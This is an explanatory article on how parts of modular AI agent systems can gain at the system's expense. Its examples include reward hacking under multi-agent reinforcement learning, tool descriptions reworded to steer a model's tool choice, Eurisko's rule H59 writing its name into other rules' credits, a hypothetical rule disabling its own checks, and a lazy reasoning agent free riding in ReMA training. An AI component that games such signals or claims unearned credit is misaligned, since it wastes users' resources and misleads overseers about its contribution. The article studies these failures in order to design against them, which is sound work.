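# Resource-exploiting components in modular AI agent systems

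## How parts of an agent system can gain at the system's expense

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads the state of a task, chooses an action such as a web search, and reads the result. Developers often build agents from many parts. Several instances of a model may work side by side, each with its own role, and share tools, a memory and a budget. A part may be there because a developer saw that the other parts used it often, because a training process rewarded it, or because a vendor supplied it. None of these reasons guarantees that the system does better with the part than without it, so a part can stay or spread while the system does worse.

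Researchers have studied parts of this problem under several names, including reward hacking, free riding and credit assignment (dividing the reward or blame for a result among the components that produced it). Few set out to study the general problem, so most of the evidence comes from narrower studies.

### An example system and what its parts share

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent system as a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication pattern and a coordination policy. It includes tools and memory in the description of each agent. This section divides the system more finely and uses "component" for any separable part, such as a model instance with a role, a tool, a rule or a single memory entry.

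A hypothetical system answers research questions using four instances of a language model: an orchestrator that divides the task and assigns the pieces, two workers with a search tool and a page reader, and a checker. A scaffold, the software around the model that supplies roles, tools, memory and a control loop, runs the instances. They share one budget of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure and price text) for the whole run.

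A user asks which battery-recycling plants have opened in Germany since 2020, and how much each can process. The orchestrator spends the first tokens on a plan, which it stores in the shared memory. It sends one worker to find the plants and the other to find their capacities. The workers share an allowance of 40 paid search calls, so a call wasted by one leaves fewer for the other. Every page a worker opens takes up room in its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. The workers write their findings to the shared memory, and the orchestrator loads these into its own window to draft an answer. The checker then compares each figure with the cited page and sends back two that do not match. By then, 30,000 tokens remain for correcting them.

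Components share tokens, money, search calls, context space and stored memory, and what one component uses is unavailable to the others. Memory is the least obvious case because storage is cheap. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that every stored token loaded into a finite context window leaves less room for new reasoning, while a missing entry can spoil a later decision. An entry takes up this room each time a component reads it.

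Real systems look much like this one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to memory, creates subagents that search in parallel, and passes the findings to a separate agent that adds the citations. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a shared memory that the orchestrator and all sub-agents write to but only the orchestrator reads, so what a sub-agent stores there can reach only the orchestrator's context window. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that two designs with a central agent and workers, orchestrator-worker and router-worker (where a router picks one worker from a fixed list), are the most common among deployed systems studied on one platform.

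### The test for an exploiting component

The system score is how well the whole system does its task, less what it costs. In the simplest version, let *p* be the share of tasks the system solves, *b* the value of a solved task and *c* the average cost of an attempt. Then

score = *b* × *p* − *c*.

A component's marginal contribution is the score with the component minus the score without it. If adding the component changes the success rate by Δ*p* and the cost by Δ*c*, its marginal contribution is *b* × Δ*p* − Δ*c*.

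The cost term includes both the component's own usage and the orchestrator's work in briefing it and reading its output. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) estimates the cost of a run by adding up each sub-agent's tokens and tool calls, plus a term for the orchestrator that depends on how many sub-agents it manages.

The score also depends on *b*, the value of a solved task. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, all running GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Five of the six were less accurate than the single agent. The sixth, EvoAgent, was 3.05 percentage points more accurate and used 1.27 times as many tokens. If *b* is low enough, EvoAgent scores lower than the single agent despite its higher accuracy.

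Developers seldom work out each component's marginal contribution. They rely instead on a selection signal, the measure by which a developer, a user or a training process decides whether to keep, use, copy or reinforce a component. Call counts, ratings, citations and training rewards can all serve as selection signals. A component is exploiting the system if its selection signal, or the profit of an outside owner, rises while its marginal contribution is negative.

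Suppose the developers of the research system add a second search component. They decide which search components to keep by how often the final answers cite each one's results. The new component returns short, quotable passages, many of them from pages that have little content and repeat each other.

| Invented figures | Without the component | With the component |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 5 | 8 |
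| Tasks solved | 70% | 66% |
| Cost per task | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Score, if a solved task is worth $10 | $6.00 | $5.40 |

The new component supplies most of the extra citations, so the developers keep it under their rule. Its marginal contribution is −$0.60 per task, and it would be negative for any choice of *b* because success fell and cost rose.

The developers could easily miss this. A few dozen runs are enough to show that citations have risen from five to eight per answer. A fall from 70% to 66% is much harder to detect. With independent runs, it takes roughly 1,100 tasks in each condition for the difference to reach two standard errors. The selection signal takes less time and fewer runs to measure than the marginal contribution, which is probably why so many teams rely on it.

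A quality problem similar to the one in this example occurred at Anthropic. Human testers noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms written to rank well in search engines over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. Automated evaluation had missed this. Anthropic does not report that any component was kept because of these choices, so the case shows only that a search result can be easy to pick but poor in substance.

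### Three sources of gain

"Gain" means only that the selection signal or the owner's profit goes up. This can happen in three ways.

The simplest way for a component to gain is for people or other components to keep it or use it more. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes developers, consumers and regulators as a source of selection pressure on AI models, since their choices determine which models people use, copy or ban. The paper is about whole agents in a wider population, but the same reasoning applies to the parts of one system.

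An experiment on tool descriptions shows most clearly how a tool can be used more without being more useful. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between two tools with the same function and changed only the description of one. They added a sentence saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When several edits were combined, the ratio of correct use between the edited tool and the original passed eleven to one. The share of cases in which the model used at least one of the tools correctly stayed at around 80%. Because the tools were identical, nothing was lost by choosing the edited one, so the experiment shows only half of what the test requires. It would show the other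 half if the promoted tool were worse or more expensive.

Agents can also make heavy use of tools that add nothing. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the marginal utility of a tool call as the chance of solving the task given all calls up to and including that one, minus the chance without it. They had a language model judge the sign of this quantity for each call on 25 software-repair tasks. Agents running GPT-5.3-Codex called Mattermost, a store of developers' chat, 49 times, and the judge found 42 calls unhelpful. Selecting tools by call count would have kept Mattermost anyway. Removing both Mattermost and a ticket tracker changed the number of tasks solved from 8 to 9 for GPT-5.3-Codex and left it at 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing the log reader as well cut the totals to 6 and 5, respectively. Twenty-five tasks is a small sample, and a difference of one task is not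 meaningful.

Training can also lead components to gain at the system's expense. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a model so that behaviour followed by reward becomes more likely. If the reward measures something other than the system score, training strengthens whatever behaviour raises that measure. Zhang's survey of reinforcement learning for teams of language-model agents gives several examples. An orchestrator given a bonus for parallel work creates sub-agents that do nothing useful. Agents rewarded for their messages write longer ones, and agents rewarded for successful tool calls make redundant calls.

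The Chinese company Moonshot has adjusted its training with this in mind. According to Zhang, it trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model on task success plus two bonuses, one for genuine speed-up and one for sub-agents that finish their work. The bonuses help the orchestrator discover parallel work early in training, then shrink to zero, so by the end it earns no bonus for creating idle sub-agents. Moonshot has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the result.

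The third source lies outside the system. A vendor that charges per call earns more when its tool is called more often, and a model provider that charges per token earns more from longer answers, whether or not the extra calls or tokens help. These owners can profit without any change in the signal inside the system, so the test mentions an outside owner's profit separately. Faghih and colleagues note that rewriting descriptions gives developers a powerful way to promote their tools, but they did not measure anyone's revenue.

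A component doesn't need aims to gain at the system's expense. A memory entry, for example, can spread if the system copies whatever it retrieves most often. In Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s, a rule known as H59 raised its own rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

A part's goal can also differ from the whole system's goal without causing harm. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) discusses a common learning design with two parts. The actor chooses actions to raise the reward that the critic predicts, and the critic learns to predict more accurately. Neither part maximises the true reward, but the pair behaves as if it did. This works because accurate predictions tie the actor's score to the true reward. In the invented search example, the difference does harm because nothing ties citations to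 correct answers.

### What does not count as exploitation

Many components lower the score without gaining by it, which is simply waste. Anthropic's early agents created 50 subagents for simple queries, and some subagents duplicated each other's searches. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent fell as a software-building system grew to about eight agents, then rose again. No component gained from the extra tokens. Much of this kind of waste can be removed. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), adding a supervising agent cut token costs on a set of competition math problems by 18.92% and raised the solve rate by 6.67%.

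The distinction matters in practice because an exploiting component's score on the selection signal rises, so a system that selects automatically will keep favouring it. Waste has no rising score to justify keeping it once a developer notices it.

Some cases can be classified either way, depending on the signal. Many software teams give coding agents a standing file of instructions about their code, and agent vendors recommend this. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. Files written by a language model made no significant difference to success and raised costs by 20% on one benchmark and 23% on the other. Files written by developers improved success by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and also raised costs. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to do more testing and exploring,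 and this accounted for much of the extra cost. A second experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no gain in correctness, though it notes that earlier studies disagree on whether the files raise or lower costs.

These files currently look like waste, at least where they raise costs, because teams keep them by convention and no measure of their performance improves. If a team instead kept each instruction according to how often agents obeyed it, a costly and useless instruction could meet the test for exploitation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rightly treats evidence that agents read and followed a file as proof only of delivery, and uses task and cost outcomes to judge benefit.

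Honest error is a separate case. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 arithmetic problems from one run of ChatEval, a design in which several roles discuss an answer. Between the first expert's answer and the final output, 36 correct answers became wrong and 6 wrong ones became correct. The discussion did more harm than good in this sample, but nothing in the design rewarded a role for overturning a correct answer. If the design had rewarded roles for each change they caused, the same figures would look much more suspicious.

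Useful redundancy can look like exploitation to anyone who tests it on too few tasks. Suppose the checker in the research system costs $0.15 per task and rescues one answer in twenty, each worth $10. The rescues are worth $0.50 per task, so the checker's marginal contribution is $0.35. Yet a trial on ten tasks has about a 60% chance of containing no rescues, in which case the checker would seem to add only cost. There is some evidence that central checking is useful. Kim and colleagues found that systems of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. They attributed the difference to the coordinator catching mistakes before combining results, but they compared whole designs, so the checking may not account for all of it.

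Removing one component at a time also undervalues backups. If two workers can each do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both appear worthless unless they are removed together. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages a component's marginal contribution over all orders in which the components could be added.

Free riding, sharing in a reward while contributing little to earning it, is the limiting case of exploitation. Δ*p* is close to zero, so the marginal contribution is about −Δ*c*, where Δ*c* is the extra resources used by including the component. A worker that repeats another worker's findings and receives half the reward does not make the answer worse, but it uses tokens and context space that other components could have used. If the system chooses which workers to keep based on reward, it keeps this one.

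## Components that take credit for other components' work

A component can gain by changing the record of who did the work, as rule H59 did in Eurisko. This takes even less effort than repeating another worker's findings, which requires at least some searching. Later research on small competing programs explained fairly precisely when a component can benefit from work it did not do. It also produced Hayek, a system whose payment rules make this difficult.

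### Eurisko and rule H59

Eurisko searched for new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. Douglas Lenat, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote it, applied it to subjects including mathematics, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. The program stored each concept as a record with named slots (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). It stored heuristics the same way, so one heuristic could examine, change or create another.

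One slot held the concept's Worth, a number between 0 and 1000. For a weapon in the war game, Worth measured how useful the weapon was on a ship. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated ships soon carried armour that it could not penetrate. A separate number measured how useful the record had been to Eurisko itself, for example in producing fruitful variants without wasting computer time. For the energy gun, this number fell from 500 to 400 after a search for analogies with other weapons produced nothing useful. When choosing what to run next, Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth, other things being equal.

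Another slot recorded the concept's creator, which could be a person or a heuristic. A heuristic that helped create valuable things gained Worth.

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth, which Lenat gives as 999. He and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but at first could not see what it did so well. They then found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. The journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) gives a slightly different version, in which the rule searched the new concepts for the highest Worth values and wrote its name in their creator slots. In either version, the rule needed only to read one slot and write to another.

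H59's selection signal clearly rose, but Lenat did not measure how much the rule hurt Eurisko's performance. The rule used some computer time, and it probably also took time from rules that did find things, because Eurisko preferred heuristics with a high Worth. H59 was therefore at least a free rider.

The rule was also easy to catch, because a near-perfect rating draws attention. During the war-game runs, Lenat read the results after about every twelve hours of machine time and removed heuristics he thought invalid. A rule that added its name to only one discovery in ten might have lasted much longer.

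### Why editable safeguards would not hold

Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could have disabled a check that deleted a rule's name from discoveries the rule had not helped to make. A variant of H59 that also disabled the check would earn a higher Worth than variants that left it alone, so the rating process would favour it. Lenat found this kind of behaviour particularly hard to prevent for this reason, and he finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify.

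A different bug in Eurisko needed no such protection. One heuristic was to eliminate all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. It was itself machine-made, and it happened to be among the first that Eurisko eliminated. It could have done far more damage than H59, but its rating did not protect it from elimination.

*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) treats the Eurisko heuristic H59 as a parasite in the loose sense of something that consumes resources and returns nothing of value. Miller and Drexler doubted that a small protected layer would be enough, arguing that protection works only if it covers every rule that assigns value. Suppose one unprotected rule consistently rates a certain heuristic highly. The heuristic can gain by passing some of its computing resources back to that rule, because this gives more influence to a rule that already rates it highly. This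 "kickback" works even if the rule's ratings don't change. Protecting every rule that assigns value would stop this, but Eurisko could then no longer improve its own standards, which was much of the reason for building it.

Their alternative was a currency that no rule can create. In Eurisko, a rule could assign value to something without giving anything up. With a conserved currency, two rules that only pay each other cannot increase their combined balance. If each starts with 50 units and pays 1 unit per round for computing time, the pair has nothing left after 50 rounds, no matter how they divide the money. They can keep running only if someone outside the pair pays them.

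### Shared rewards in classifier systems

John Holland, a pioneer of evolutionary computation, had already given his classifier systems something like a currency. He wanted to solve a problem that Marvin Minsky described in 1961 (quoted in Miller and Drexler, *Markets and Computation*, 1988). A program that makes a million decisions in winning a chess game could give each one a millionth of the credit, but learning would then take impossibly long.

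A classifier is a simple rule that posts a message when a certain other message is present. Each rule has a strength, and rules that match the current messages bid part of it for the right to act. The winners act and pass their bids to the rules whose messages triggered them, which have already passed their own bids to the rules before them. When the system earns a reward, the rules active at that moment receive it. Over many trials, strength moves back along the chain, so a rule that acts early in a long chain can still gain from the result. Holland called this the bucket brigade. *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (Smith, 2008) describes how a genetic algorithm shapes the pool of rules over the longer term.

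In a classifier system, rules can take credit for other rules' work when the final reward is distributed. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, point out that many rules are active at once, so no single rule has a clear claim to the reward and the active rules usually share it. Eric Baum had argued in 1996 that when rewards are shared, any rule can gain by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm.

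Suppose three rules solve a problem 90% of the time and split a reward of 12 equally when they succeed, so each earns 3.6 per attempt on average. A fourth rule becomes active alongside them, and its action lowers the success rate to 60%. The system's average reward falls from 10.8 to 7.2 per attempt, and the fourth rule receives a quarter of that, or 1.8. If it loses 0.5 by being active, it still gains 1.3 per attempt.

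In general, let a new rule join *n* others, let *R* be the reward, let *p′* be the success rate once the rule has joined, and let *c* be its cost of being active. Joining pays whenever

*p′* × *R* / (*n* + 1) > *c*.

This condition does not include the success rate without the new rule, so the rule can profit whether it raised success from 30% to 60% or lowered it from 90% to 60%. Teams of language models that train on a shared reward have the same problem.

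Shared rewards were probably not the only reason classifier systems disappointed. According to Baum and Durdanovic, these systems rarely kept stable chains of more than a few rules. The payments are stable only if bids tend to rise along a chain, since a rule loses money if it pays more than the next rule bids. Programmers naturally give high bids to urgent rules, including rules that have to act early. Many sensible-looking programs therefore go broke even when no rule exploits another.

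### How Hayek pays its agents

Baum (1996) proposed a different kind of economy, the Hayek machine, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. The version that he and Igor Durdanovic published in 2000 contains a thousand or more small programs, each with its own wealth. They call these programs agents, but they are short expressions made of tests, loops and actions, and have little in common with a language model.

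The main test was a stacking problem in Blocks World, a standard simulated setting for planning research. The system sees a target stack of coloured blocks and three other stacks that hold the same blocks in a jumble. It must copy the target onto one of the three stacks, moving one block at a time, then declare that it has finished. A correct copy of a stack of *n* blocks earns *n* units. Anything else, including partial progress, earns nothing.

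The system works as follows:

1. Every agent simulates its program on the current position and computes a number, in effect an estimate of what the resulting position is worth. It bids this number or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction. The first winner pays its bid to the outside world.
3. The winner carries out its actions and now owns the position. It receives the winning bid of the next auction or, if it has completed the problem, the reward.
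4. Agents pay a resource tax on every instruction they execute. The published code sets it at one millionth of a unit.
5. An agent with enough wealth creates a mutated copy of itself, provides its starting capital, and later collects about a tenth of its profits. Hayek removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital and returns what is left to the agent's creator.

Baum and Durdanovic list the bids for one puzzle from Rush Hour, a game in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a marked car out. The reward was 13. The profits below exclude the tax and the payments to creators.

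| Auction | Winner | Paid | Received | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | a1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | a1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
| 4 | a1198 | 13.741 | 13.853 (from itself) | 0.112 |
| 5 | a1198 | 13.853 | 13.000 | −0.853 |

The bids rise as the puzzle gets closer to a solution. Agent a1198 bid slightly too much at the end and lost 0.741 over its two turns, although it made money on other puzzles. The profits add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the first bid of 6.749. In any chain, the agents' combined profit before tax is the reward *R* minus the first bid *b*₁, because each payment between agents is a cost to one and income to another.

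### Why a new agent has to bring in more reward

Baum and Durdanovic base the design on principles that they credit to Miller and Drexler: everything of value belongs to some agent, exchanges between agents are voluntary, and agents cannot create or destroy money by trading. Hayek satisfies the ownership principle by auctioning the whole world to one agent at a time. The exchange is voluntary because the current owner can keep the world by outbidding the other agents, and it loses no money by doing so because it pays itself.

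A new agent that tries to add a useless step after the third auction in the table has to bid more than a1198's 13.741 to win. Its step leaves the puzzle no closer to a solution, so a1198 will still pay only about 13.741 for the resulting position, and the new agent loses money. If the step does damage and leaves a position worth only 10, the new agent loses at least 3.74. It bears this loss itself, whereas the other rules bore the loss in the classifier example. Hayek removes agents that fall below their starting capital, so a single loss eliminates an agent that has not yet earned anything.

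Trading cannot increase the agents' combined profit, so if the world pays no more than before, whatever a new agent gains must come from other agents. Rational agents refuse trades on which they lose, so the new agent can profit only by increasing what the world pays. A component like H59 would gain nothing by adding its name to a list, because payment depends on who owned the position.

A rational agent must do more here than refuse bad trades, because it can also lose business to a rival in a trade it takes no part in. Suppose an established agent bids 4 for a position that it can turn into one worth 7. A new agent bids 5, turns the position into one worth only 6, and makes a profit of 1, even though the system's expected reward falls. The established agent could have prevented this by bidding 6. The argument therefore holds only if bids are close to what positions are worth. Baum and Durdanovic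 rely on competition to achieve this, since agents that bid too low lose auctions.

Hayek can also reward authorship without encouraging another H59. In one version, specialised agents wrote new agents and received part of any profits their creations made, so they gained nothing from creating useless ones. After a week, this version performed 30% to 50% better than a control that discarded the creators' agents and used random mutations instead. But the creators took a lot of computation to run, and the system did no better overall than the simpler design.

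### What happened when the principles were broken

Hayek's best run solved almost 90% of problems with three colours and goal stacks 200 blocks high. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence with a reward only at the end, so credit had to be divided correctly over an unusually long chain. Some agents cleared away wrong blocks, most added correct ones, and a few declared the stack finished.

The researchers had supplied a function that counts the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek handled goals of about 50 blocks. A neural network they trained for comparison had the same function and an easier version of the problem, but reached only eight blocks. The function clearly helped, but it does not account for Hayek's advantage over the network.

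To test the principles, Baum and Durdanovic violated them one at a time. They first weakened ownership by choosing each winner at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as some researchers had recommended for classifier systems. Everything else stayed the same. These runs never solved a problem of more than six blocks, even with the counting function.

The economic explanation is that an owner could no longer refuse a bad offer. Suppose an agent has paid 9 for a position and receives bids of 10 and 1. The low bidder wins one time in eleven. It pays 1, damages the position and sells it for 3, making a profit of 2, while the previous owner loses 8. But random choice also does harm simply because the best of hundreds of similar bids seldom wins, and a long solution fails if it includes many bad moves. The experiment does not separate the two effects. A better control would keep the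 random choice but compensate the owner whenever a lower bid won.

Breaking the conservation of money was just as destructive. Baum had tried giving new agents money from outside the system, and bugs in the code created money more than once. In each case, agents that exploited the new source took over, and cooperation on the actual problems disappeared. Charging components too much for the resources they use can also ruin a system. When the resource tax removed money too quickly, the population collapsed into essentially random agents, so the tax had to stay below about a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction.

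Baum and Durdanovic describe the money experiments in words and give no scores. Each run took a day or more, and results varied considerably between runs. The direction of these effects is believable, especially since some came from accidental bugs, but their size is unknown.

### Which assumptions survive with language models

Conservation of money is the easiest principle to carry over to agents built on language models. A scaffold can keep accounts in ordinary code that the models cannot edit, so a model cannot create dollars or tokens by claiming to have them. This ledger is a protected layer like Lenat's, but it only has to protect balances and ownership, so the standards for judging work can still change. The bugs in Hayek show that the ledger must also be correct. But most selection signals in current systems are not conserved. In the earlier example of a search component that supplied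 extra citations, the number of citations per answer could rise without an equal loss elsewhere.

Rational bidding is harder to obtain. Hayek started with random code and needed a few hundred thousand problems to develop good agents. New agents still caused failures after that, and Baum and Durdanovic calculated their main score only from problems during which no new agent entered. A team of four language models that has run a few hundred tasks has no comparable history. The models start with far more competence than random code, but they may not be able to price each other's work.

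A Hayek agent bids on the position it has simulated, while an orchestrator that buys a worker's findings has less to go on, since it mostly sees the worker's own report. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording tool descriptions was enough to change which of several identical tools a model chose, so a model may well overpay for a persuasive report. *Comparative Ecology* accepts that markets will suffer from fraud and expects wary buyers and reputation services to limit it, but checking also costs money.

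Letting models simulate their work before bidding would help, but if four models each carry out a step so that the system can choose the best result, that step uses about four times as many tokens. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be realistically tried beforehand.

Even accurate bids can hide differences in risk. Smith notes that rules in classifier systems generally don't take risk into account. Such a system assigns the same value to a rule that earns 5 every time and a rule that earns 10 half the time, even if its users would much prefer the steady one.

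The assumption of a single owner fails when models work in parallel. In the battery-recycling example, one worker finds the plants while another finds their capacities. Suppose the answer is worth $10 with both sets of findings and nothing with only one. Removing either worker loses the full $10, so each has a marginal contribution of $10 before costs. Paying both workers that amount would take $20, but the user pays only $10. A system that conserves money therefore cannot pay every component its marginal contribution.

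Giving each worker $5 makes the payments add up to the total and matches their Shapley values. But if the rule is to split the money equally among all participants, a third worker would receive $3.33 just for taking part, which is the same problem as with the classifier. A useless third worker's Shapley value would be zero. However, calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score of every possible combination of workers, which means 8 combinations for three workers and 1,024 for ten. Developers could instead run the workers one after another and keep a single owner, but they would lose the time saved by parallel work.

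Hayek also depends on the external reward matching the intended task. Blocks World gives a reward only for an exact copy of the stack, but a research system's reward may come from a user or another model that cannot check every claim. If a convincing wrong answer earns as much as a correct one, components can increase their reward by producing convincing wrong answers. The system's score can then fall even if every payment between components is fair. This seems to me the most serious limit on applying Hayek's result to language models, because its principles govern only the interactions between components.

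### Computational markets

Miller and Drexler's wider proposal in *Markets and Computation* gives each block of memory and slice of processor time its own owner, so it does not require one owner for the whole world. Programs pay for what they use and pass the cost on to the programs they serve, perhaps with a royalty added, so the user at the end of the chain pays for everything. Programs cannot read or alter each other's contents, and can obtain resources only by agreement.

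*Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) illustrates the need to charge for processor time with the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. Suppose two programs run one process each, so each has half of the processor's time. If one starts eight more processes, it gets nine of every ten turns, and the other program's share falls from half to a tenth. If programs had to buy their time, the extra processes would cost their owner money. The paper adds that the price should settle near the cost of adding another processor, since owners could profit by adding machines if it stayed much higher.

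Memory would work similarly. An item would stay in storage only while some program paid rent for it, and a program would keep a stored result only if storing it cost less than the expected cost of recomputing it. A system of language models could likewise charge a component for starting sub-agents or filling another component's context window.

These prices reflect the cost side of a component's marginal contribution well, but the benefit side much less well, because several programs may still produce one result together. Miller and Drexler expect the programs to negotiate their shares in advance. Simple programs could begin with a fixed rule such as the bucket brigade, and competition would then favour programs that negotiate better. The proposal does not guarantee that the agreed shares will match what each program contributed.

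Trading also adds overhead for accounting and negotiation. *Markets and Computation* draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because making a separate bargain for every small task is expensive. Miller and Drexler likewise expect small programs to form "firms" that divide their income by simple internal rules. They gave this overhead as one reason why nobody had built a full computational market by 1988. Accounting should be a smaller burden now, since a ledger entry takes almost no computation compared with a language-model call. Negotiation may not be, because models that bargain in words use tokens on every message. Forming firms also leaves the problem of dividing a shared reward within each firm.

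Thomas Malone, who studied how organisations coordinate their work, had suggested that programmers could avoid much of this overhead by writing programs that do not take advantage of each other. Miller and Drexler thought this reasonable for fixed programs by one author or team, but did not expect it to work in an open system with components from many authors, or in one where programs evolve. An agent system that uses outside vendors' tools is open in this sense, and one that automatically keeps and copies its highest-rated parts is evolving, even if a single team wrote all of it. H59, for example, arose in Eurisko, which had one main author.

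## Agents that contribute little when reward is shared

Rules in classifier systems could benefit from a shared reward just by being active when it arrived. An agent in a team of language models can also benefit from a shared reward while leaving the work to a teammate. Researchers have observed this in two settings, which have different causes and remedies. In one, a training algorithm reinforces idle replies. In the other, a model plays a game for a private payoff and keeps its tokens for itself.

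### Why one team reward is a weak signal

Suppose a team of *n* agents earns a score that is the sum of *n* independent parts, one from each agent, and each part varies equally from run to run. If every agent receives the total as its reward, each agent's own part accounts for only 1/*n* of the variation in that reward. Detecting a given improvement in one agent's work then takes *n* times as many runs as it would if the training process measured that agent's part alone.

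Long runs make the problem worse because the reward usually arrives only at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agent runs often last 10 to more than 100 turns. If a run fails, a wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Noise alone doesn't make agents contribute little, however. If an agent's blank replies make the team fail more often, the average reward after a blank reply is lower, and with enough runs training will discourage such replies. A shared reward slows this correction. An agent will drift towards doing little only if something else favours idle replies, or if they barely affect the team's results because a teammate does the work anyway.

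### The lazy reasoning agent

*ReMA* (2025) introduced a method for training two agents to solve problems together. A planning agent, which the paper calls the meta-thinking agent, decides what to do next and monitors progress. A reasoning agent carries out the steps. They take turns until the planning agent ends the discussion, and the reasoning agent then states the final answer. Both agents use the same language model weights and differ only in their instructions. Training therefore reinforces ways of replying in each role rather than choosing between two separate models.

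ReMA uses a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) for training. The system attempts each question several times, and GRPO calculates an advantage for each attempt, which is the scaled difference between its reward and the average reward across those attempts. Training makes the replies in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. ReMA gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, whichever agent produced it.

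Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that the reasoning agent in ReMA often drifted into returning blanks, or into copying and summarising the planning agent's output. This surprised the researchers, who expected the harm from idle replies to build up and training to discourage them. The agents act in sequence, so each reply becomes part of the text the next agent works from.

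One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks for the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planning agent did the entire calculation itself. It accounted for the repeated L but missed the second E, and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent returned a blank, the planning agent closed the discussion, and the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. In a system trained with their method, the planning agent instead asked which letters were repeated, and the reasoning agent found both pairs.

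### Measuring an agent's influence

To measure this drift, Zhang and colleagues adapted a technique called attention suppression. Attention is the mechanism through which earlier words affect a language model's next prediction. The measurement works as follows:

1. The model predicts the next step in the discussion as usual, which gives a probability for each possible next token.
2. The researchers block all attention to the tokens of one earlier reply, in every layer of the model, and the model predicts the same step again.
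3. They compare the two sets of probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is a token's probability in one prediction and *q* its probability in the other.

If blocking a reply changes nothing, the divergence is zero. Suppose two possible words normally have predicted probabilities of 80% and 20%, and blocking the reply makes them 50% each. The divergence is then about 0.19, using natural logarithms. A small value means the reply had little effect on what came next.

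Influence is different from marginal contribution, since a reply that misleads the other agent has a large influence but does harm. A checker that confirms a correct answer may have almost no influence in that run, even though it would be valuable if the answer were wrong. Influence is still a suitable measure for blank or copied replies, since a copy adds nothing the model can't already read in the original.

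Under ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at the beginning of training and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's influence grew. The researchers also compared accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a model with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family of September 2024:

| Setting | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 75.0% |
| Pair trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
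| ReMA with instructions against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Fourth setting | 78.4% |

In the third setting, Zhang and colleagues instructed the reasoning agent never to return a blank and the planning agent to leave the calculation to the reasoning agent. This narrowed the gap in influence but did not close it. They do not name the fourth setting in their text, but it is almost certainly their own method, Dr. MAMR, which scores 78.60% on the same problems in their main results.

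The accuracy differences are small. The fall from 75.0% to 74.4% is three problems out of 500, which could easily be chance, and even the fourth setting is only 17 problems ahead of the untrained pair. The fall in influence is much better evidence of laziness than the MATH500 scores.

A broader comparison does suggest that the pair was a poor use of two agents. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, a single agent trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 55.08% with the 7-billion-parameter model, while ReMA averaged 51.97%. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were closer, at 58.05% for the single agent and 57.24% for ReMA, and ReMA did better on some individual benchmarks. ReMA training did help the 7-billion pair, since the untrained pair averaged 50.24%. But these figures compare whole designs, so they do not measure the reasoning agent's marginal contribution. ReMA may also have done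 badly for other reasons. *ReMA* reports that the multi-turn version is highly sensitive to the limits on reply length and number of turns.

In longer training, ReMA's reward on the training problems collapsed to zero after about 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it collapsed after about 20 steps. Free riding alone cannot explain a complete collapse, because an idle agent gains only while its teammate keeps earning the reward.

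### Does dividing by the number of turns cause laziness?

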